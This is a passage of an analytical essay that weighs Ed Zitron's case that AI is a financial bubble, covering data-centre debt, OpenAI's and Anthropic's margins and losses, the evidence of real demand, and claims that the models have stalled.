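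In Zitron's version, the market for rented computing replaces house prices. Developers borrow to build data centres and can repay only if that market grows enormously. If it doesn't, they will leave some sites half-built and others finished but empty, and their lenders will have security worth much less than the loans. An empty data centre is in one respect worse security than an empty house, because its chips lose value quickly.

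The finance newsletter Notes on the Crises rejected the subprime comparison in July 2026, in *No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI's "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"*. It takes no position on how large the market for computing must become, and says its objection would hold even if Zitron's worst cases of abandoned data centres came true. So the two sides could agree that lenders will lose a lot of money and still disagree about whether a crisis like 2008 would follow. An investor who loses savings on a data-centre bond is poorer, but the loss stops there. Losses spread when the investor has borrowed against the bond, or when frightened lenders stop lending to everyone else. To support the comparison, Zitron needs to show that the borrowers are weak, who holds their debt, and how those holders are funded.

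Notes on the Crises sent Zitron a draft, and he agreed to answer in an article of his own. He said in advance that the main question was how much investment might come from outside the "big four", judging by the smaller companies' own projections. Nvidia's results give him some support, since its sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year. Some of the hyperscalers' projects also rely on outside money. Meta is to put up 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and then lease them, which leaves about $33 billion for others to provide. But Nvidia's non-hyperscaler customers also include established businesses that can pay in cash, so the growth in sales to this group doesn't measure risky debt.

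Few economists have answered Zitron by name, and those who comment on whether AI is a bubble are not necessarily assessing his reasoning. The Bank of England, for example, has warned about the growing use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure. Its concern overlaps with Zitron's, but warning of a risk is not the same as forecasting a crash, let alone endorsing a comparison with subprime mortgages.

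### Too many data centres, or too few?

Zitron argues both that the industry is building far more data centres than it needs and that many of the promised data centres are not getting built. Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, objects that these two complaints are in tension.

Both can be true if the complaints concern different things. Companies can announce far too much and finish only part of it. Delays can also ruin a builder regardless of demand. In Zitron's example of CoreWeave in Denton, the loan repayments start on a fixed date, but the customer pays only once the building is ready. And Nvidia can record a sale before the buyer has anywhere to install the chips. Those chips would add to Nvidia's revenue but age without earning their owner anything. Nvidia's headline results and the hyperscalers' spending totals don't show how many chips are waiting to be installed.

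But Piper is right that the complaints have opposite implications for a glut. Every delayed data centre keeps computing power scarce for longer and makes it easier for the finished ones to find customers. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. This supports Zitron's view that the industry's timetables are unrealistic, but it means Microsoft wanted more capacity than it could get, so he can't also count the delay as evidence that nobody needs the building. OpenAI's reduction of its computing plans to about $600 billion likewise makes a glut less likely, because it leaves fewer data centres to fill.

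### The fall in AI shares

Investors have turned against AI shares even though spending is still rising. By 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, their longest slide since 2008, and the company had lost $2.6 trillion in value. Dina reports that the shares fell 14% that day, three days after Nvidia announced that its revenue had doubled. In 2025 Zitron had wondered whether very good results from Nvidia would reinflate the bubble or whether the market would not care, and in this case the results didn't help.

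Nvidia's shares fell again on 4 December, by 7.8%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Most shares outside technology did better. Nvidia's fall was partly due to problems specific to the company, including the late report and senators' questioning of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips. Zitron's argument about chip demand doesn't cover such problems.

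The other cause fits his argument closely. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) says Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave's also dropped, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal target. Both supply OpenAI with computing power. Investors evidently believe, as Zitron does, that OpenAI's problems can hurt its suppliers. They are also asking whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

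So far the damage has been to share prices. Lower share prices could reduce spending by making it harder for companies to raise money, and smaller, indebted companies would probably be affected first. The hyperscalers last gave guidance in October, before the steepest falls, so their next results will be the first good evidence of whether the sell-off has changed their plans.

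## Do his arguments about losses, demand and stalled models hold up?

Whether the data centres pay off depends partly on whether AI companies can make money from their users. Zitron thinks they can't. In September 2025 he wrote that generative AI is "at its core, unprofitable", and that OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies building on their models had no way out except "massive, unrealistic price increases". In *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024* he claimed that every ChatGPT user loses the company money, "regardless of whether they pay". On a podcast in November 2025 he put OpenAI's inference costs alone at two or three times its revenue.

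If he is right, growth increases losses. A company that spends $3 to earn $2 loses twice as much when its sales double. If it instead spent $1 to earn $2, it could put the difference towards fixed costs such as training, and with enough customers it would cover them.

### OpenAI's gross margin

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this distinction in June 2026, in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, using OpenAI accounts that Zitron had published a few days earlier. As OpenAI grew, its cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, but its gross margin also rose, from 28% to 43%. In 2025 it took in $5.57 billion more than it recorded as the cost of serving its customers.

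Zitron's claim had come from an earlier leak. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* put OpenAI's inference bill at $1.005 billion in the third quarter of 2024, against revenue of "at least $696 million". The bill for the first half of 2025 was $5.02 billion, according to Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025). Zitron had no direct figure for revenue, so he calculated $2.27 billion for the same half-year from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which he took to be 20% of sales. As Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out, he then claimed that everyone else's reports "massively" overstated OpenAI's sales, and the audited accounts contradict him. For his figure to be right, OpenAI would have had to bring in $10.8 billion of revenue in the second half of the year, nearly five times as much as in the first.

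The leaked inference bill is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's accounts. It was $5.02 billion for half a year, on course to exceed the $7.5 billion that OpenAI recorded as its total cost of revenue for 2025. Unless the leak was wrong, OpenAI must have booked some of that spending under another heading.

### Who pays for the free users?

The obvious candidate is the computing that free users consume. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and only 50 million paying subscribers. Lovely assumes that cost of revenue includes the computing for all of them. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the institute Epoch AI suspect otherwise in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). They note that reported sales and marketing spending jumped from $300 million in 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, and they think the later figure includes computing for free users as a form of advertising.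 They estimate that this computing came to around $4 billion for 2025.

The leaked accounts don't settle the matter. OpenAI's sales and marketing expenses were $5.73 billion, enough to include $4 billion of computing. But according to Zitron, only $527 million of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, compared with $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates the cost of free use at $2.9 billion and deducts it when calculating a gross margin of 33%.

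The claim that OpenAI loses money on its paying customers doesn't hold up whether or not the $7.5 billion includes free users. The margin on paying customers is 43% if it excludes them and higher if it includes them. In *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, Muppidi reports a narrower internal measure, the share of revenue left after computing costs for paying users. It rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025.

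The booking does affect how far OpenAI has to grow. Break-even revenue is the company's other costs divided by its gross margin, so a small margin makes the target very large:

| Assumption | Gross margin | Other costs per year | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 accounts, with other costs frozen | 43% | $26.5 billion | $62 billion |
| The same, with $4 billion of free use moved into cost of revenue | 12% | $22.5 billion | $187 billion |
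| 2025 margin, with other costs at their recent pace | 43% | $71 billion | $167 billion |

The first figure isn't far above OpenAI's current run rate of about $50 billion, but OpenAI hasn't frozen its other costs. The last line is based on its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, its latest quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion and an unchanged gross margin. The middle line is pessimistic in another way, because it's based on free use growing as fast as revenue. So Lovely is right that OpenAI could grow its way to a profit, but its revenue would have to grow much faster than its spending, which hasn't happened recently.

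### Does training count?

Lovely reports that Zitron replied by arguing that training costs should count towards gross margin, which Lovely calls moving the goalposts. It is a different claim from his original one, because a training run costs the same whether the model has a million customers or a billion. But it's a better argument. If customers leave whenever a rival has a stronger model, OpenAI has to keep training new models to retain them, and training becomes a permanent cost of staying in business. One could say something similar about marketing, on which OpenAI spent slightly more in 2025 than its entire gross profit.

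Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 didn't earn back its development cost before a newer model replaced it.

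Their choice of four months is arbitrary, as they admit, and some of that research will also have helped later models. They also disclose that Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though this finding is unfavorable to both. The audited accounts, which came out later, don't change the result. They show a better gross margin than the researchers assumed, but they also show research spending of $19.18 billion for the year, above the researchers' estimate of $15 billion.

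Anthropic is a better test of whether growth makes losses worse, because its revenue has grown much faster. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters figures showing an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, or $1.75 for every dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026, the operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about four cents per dollar, according to the company's S-1, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The S-1 also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that reflects the rising value of notes that convert into shares, much like the charge in OpenAI's accounts.

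Zitron responds that Anthropic's second-quarter profit depended on cheap computing from SpaceX, according to a secondhand account in FMTC's *Will Sour Ed Zitron Have His Bitter Revenge*. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit that quarter, which excludes staff pay in shares, was about $2.2 billion, or 19% of its $11.6 billion revenue. It spent $5.6 billion on computing. To account for the whole profit, discounts would have had to cut its total computing bill by more than a quarter. That is possible, but SpaceX is only one of several suppliers, and a discount doesn't explain why the loss per dollar fell so far.

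He has a stronger case about what comes next. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $44 billion a year, about two-thirds of Anthropic's current annualised revenue. The company can afford this if its sales hold up, but if they fall by half, it will be in serious trouble, even with the $131 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June.

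### Have subsidies ended in higher prices?

Zitron expected that AI companies would have to make users pay the direct cost of their usage, and he didn't believe that users "will be enthusiastic to do so". Anthropic has largely made this change. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026), and revenue still grew fourteenfold.

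Zitron was closer on usage limits, which flat-rate subscriptions do have. He found users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, who had used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan, and took this as proof that subscriptions are "deeply unprofitable". In The Argument, Kelsey Piper compares such users to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which can lose money on them and still profit from the typical customer. OpenAI's gross margin suggests that she is right about the average customer. Meanwhile, the price per unit of AI output has dropped, although a customer's bill can still rise if software agents use many more units.

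### Is the demand real?

In spring 2026 Zitron asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion in April. He suspected that either the numbers were false or Silicon Valley was subsidising Anthropic through an "industry-wide token-burning psychosis". (Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies measure and bill usage.) He also compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud, and wrote that "while I don't have proof" he would bet that OpenAI counted free tokens as revenue and then as marketing costs.

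Piper replied in April that this would be a straightforward crime. She also objected that each of his accusations supported the next, so once he had dismissed the revenue, he could dismiss every investment plan that relied on it.

The accounts that Zitron obtained two months later don't support his theory. The scheme he described would inflate revenue and marketing costs by the same amount, so nobody could detect it from OpenAI's loss figure. But auditors check revenue, and Zitron published their total of $13.07 billion without disputing it. Auditors have missed frauds before, including Enron's, so the audit doesn't prove honesty, but Zitron needs evidence for his suspicion and has so far offered none.

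The figures in Anthropic's S-1 explain the jump in revenue that he questioned. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or about $1.6 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.9 billion a month in the second. The April figure that he did not find credible falls between the two averages, as you would expect from a company growing that quickly.

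He had also told the Carnegie Endowment's Jon Bateman that nobody knew who Anthropic's customers were, because "Anthropic does not break out their revenue based on customers". That was a reasonable objection in 2025. Anthropic's S-1 has since disclosed 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. The filing also contains some evidence for sceptics. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, many of the largest customers have no long-term contract, and Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later caught breaking its usage policies. Growth has also slowed. Third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, according to CNBC's report in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. That was about 45% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. Mowshowitz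 (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' and expects growth to pick up again.

None of this shows why customers buy, and companies can waste money on AI. If Zitron's "psychosis" explains their spending, many of them should cut back once their budgets tighten. But customers are already spending much more than he allowed for. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to the $30 billion a year that he thought the whole industry was worth.

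### The $3.6 billion estimate

Zitron had earlier tried to check Anthropic's revenue with a spreadsheet based on the revenue rates reported during 2025. He added up the periods and got $3.6 billion for the year, which he thought suspiciously low compared with the company's claims. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that the spreadsheet left out 1 to 10 February and counted 1 to 10 March twice, two mistakes that nearly cancel out. It also counted the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one and skipped from 21 October to 1 November. Another commenter noticed that it included a 30 February.

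Zitron's autumn errors left out about 41 days from the part of the year when Anthropic was earning the most. At the $700 million a month he gave for December, those days would add about $940 million in revenue, or somewhat less at autumn rates. Revenue in the draft prospectus was nearly $4.6 billion, about $1 billion above his estimate, so the missing days account for most of the discrepancy that had made him suspicious.

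### Gemini and Cursor

In another forecast about demand, Zitron dismissed as absurd the idea that Google's Gemini would reach 500 million users. According to Luu, it passed that number and reached 750 million. User numbers are weak evidence of willingness to pay, because Google can put Gemini in front of people who never asked for it. But Zitron had himself accused Google of forcing AI into everything, so he should have expected a high number.

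He also wrongly predicted that Cursor would sell cheaply. The $60 billion price shows that he misjudged what buyers would pay, but it doesn't show that Cursor is worth that much, because a buyer can overpay, particularly in a bubble.

### Have the models stopped improving?

In July 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI was peaking, that it "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" and that it wasn't getting much more efficient. That December he described generative AI products as "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

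AI models improved on tests that outsiders can mark during the year in which Zitron saw no change in their ability. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days to solve some of them. In July 2025 a newer Google model reached gold-medal standard, reading the problems in ordinary English and finishing within the contest's four and a half hours.

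Reports from everyday use also suggest that models have improved, though this evidence is more anecdotal. Luu, who distrusts many AI benchmarks, found AI fact-checks of his writing nearly useless in 2025 and "halfway decent" in September 2026. He also had a model write a new text-search engine, which took a few minutes of his own time. He thinks hiring people to do the same project would once have cost over a million dollars.

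Zitron expected models to reach a limit because hallucinations would not get rarer and companies were running out of text to train on. Luu thinks both reasons were visibly wrong at the time. Even in 2024, a programmer could run a model's code, return the errors to the model and repeat until the program passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but fewer of them reached the user. Developers can also train models on tasks that a computer marks automatically, which doesn't require more text from the internet. Both methods work best where a machine can check the answer, so they are a weaker reply to Zitron's complaint about hallucinations in work such as legal research or news summaries.

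Piper wrote in April 2026 that running a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI's cost of revenue still nearly tripled in 2025, because more people used its models and they mostly wanted the newest ones. Zitron was right that total costs kept rising, but he treated that as a sign that the technology wasn't getting cheaper.

By mid-2026 Zitron had conceded limited improvement in some areas, according to Luu, who adds that Zitron often contradicts himself on the subject. He could concede much more and still keep his financial case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within about three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and cheaper models put pressure on companies that charge by usage. Rapid progress could therefore ruin some AI developers if each new model loses its lead before it has earned back its cost. Piper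 herself doubts that coding, the biggest use so far, is a large enough market to justify all the planned data centres if the models stop improving.
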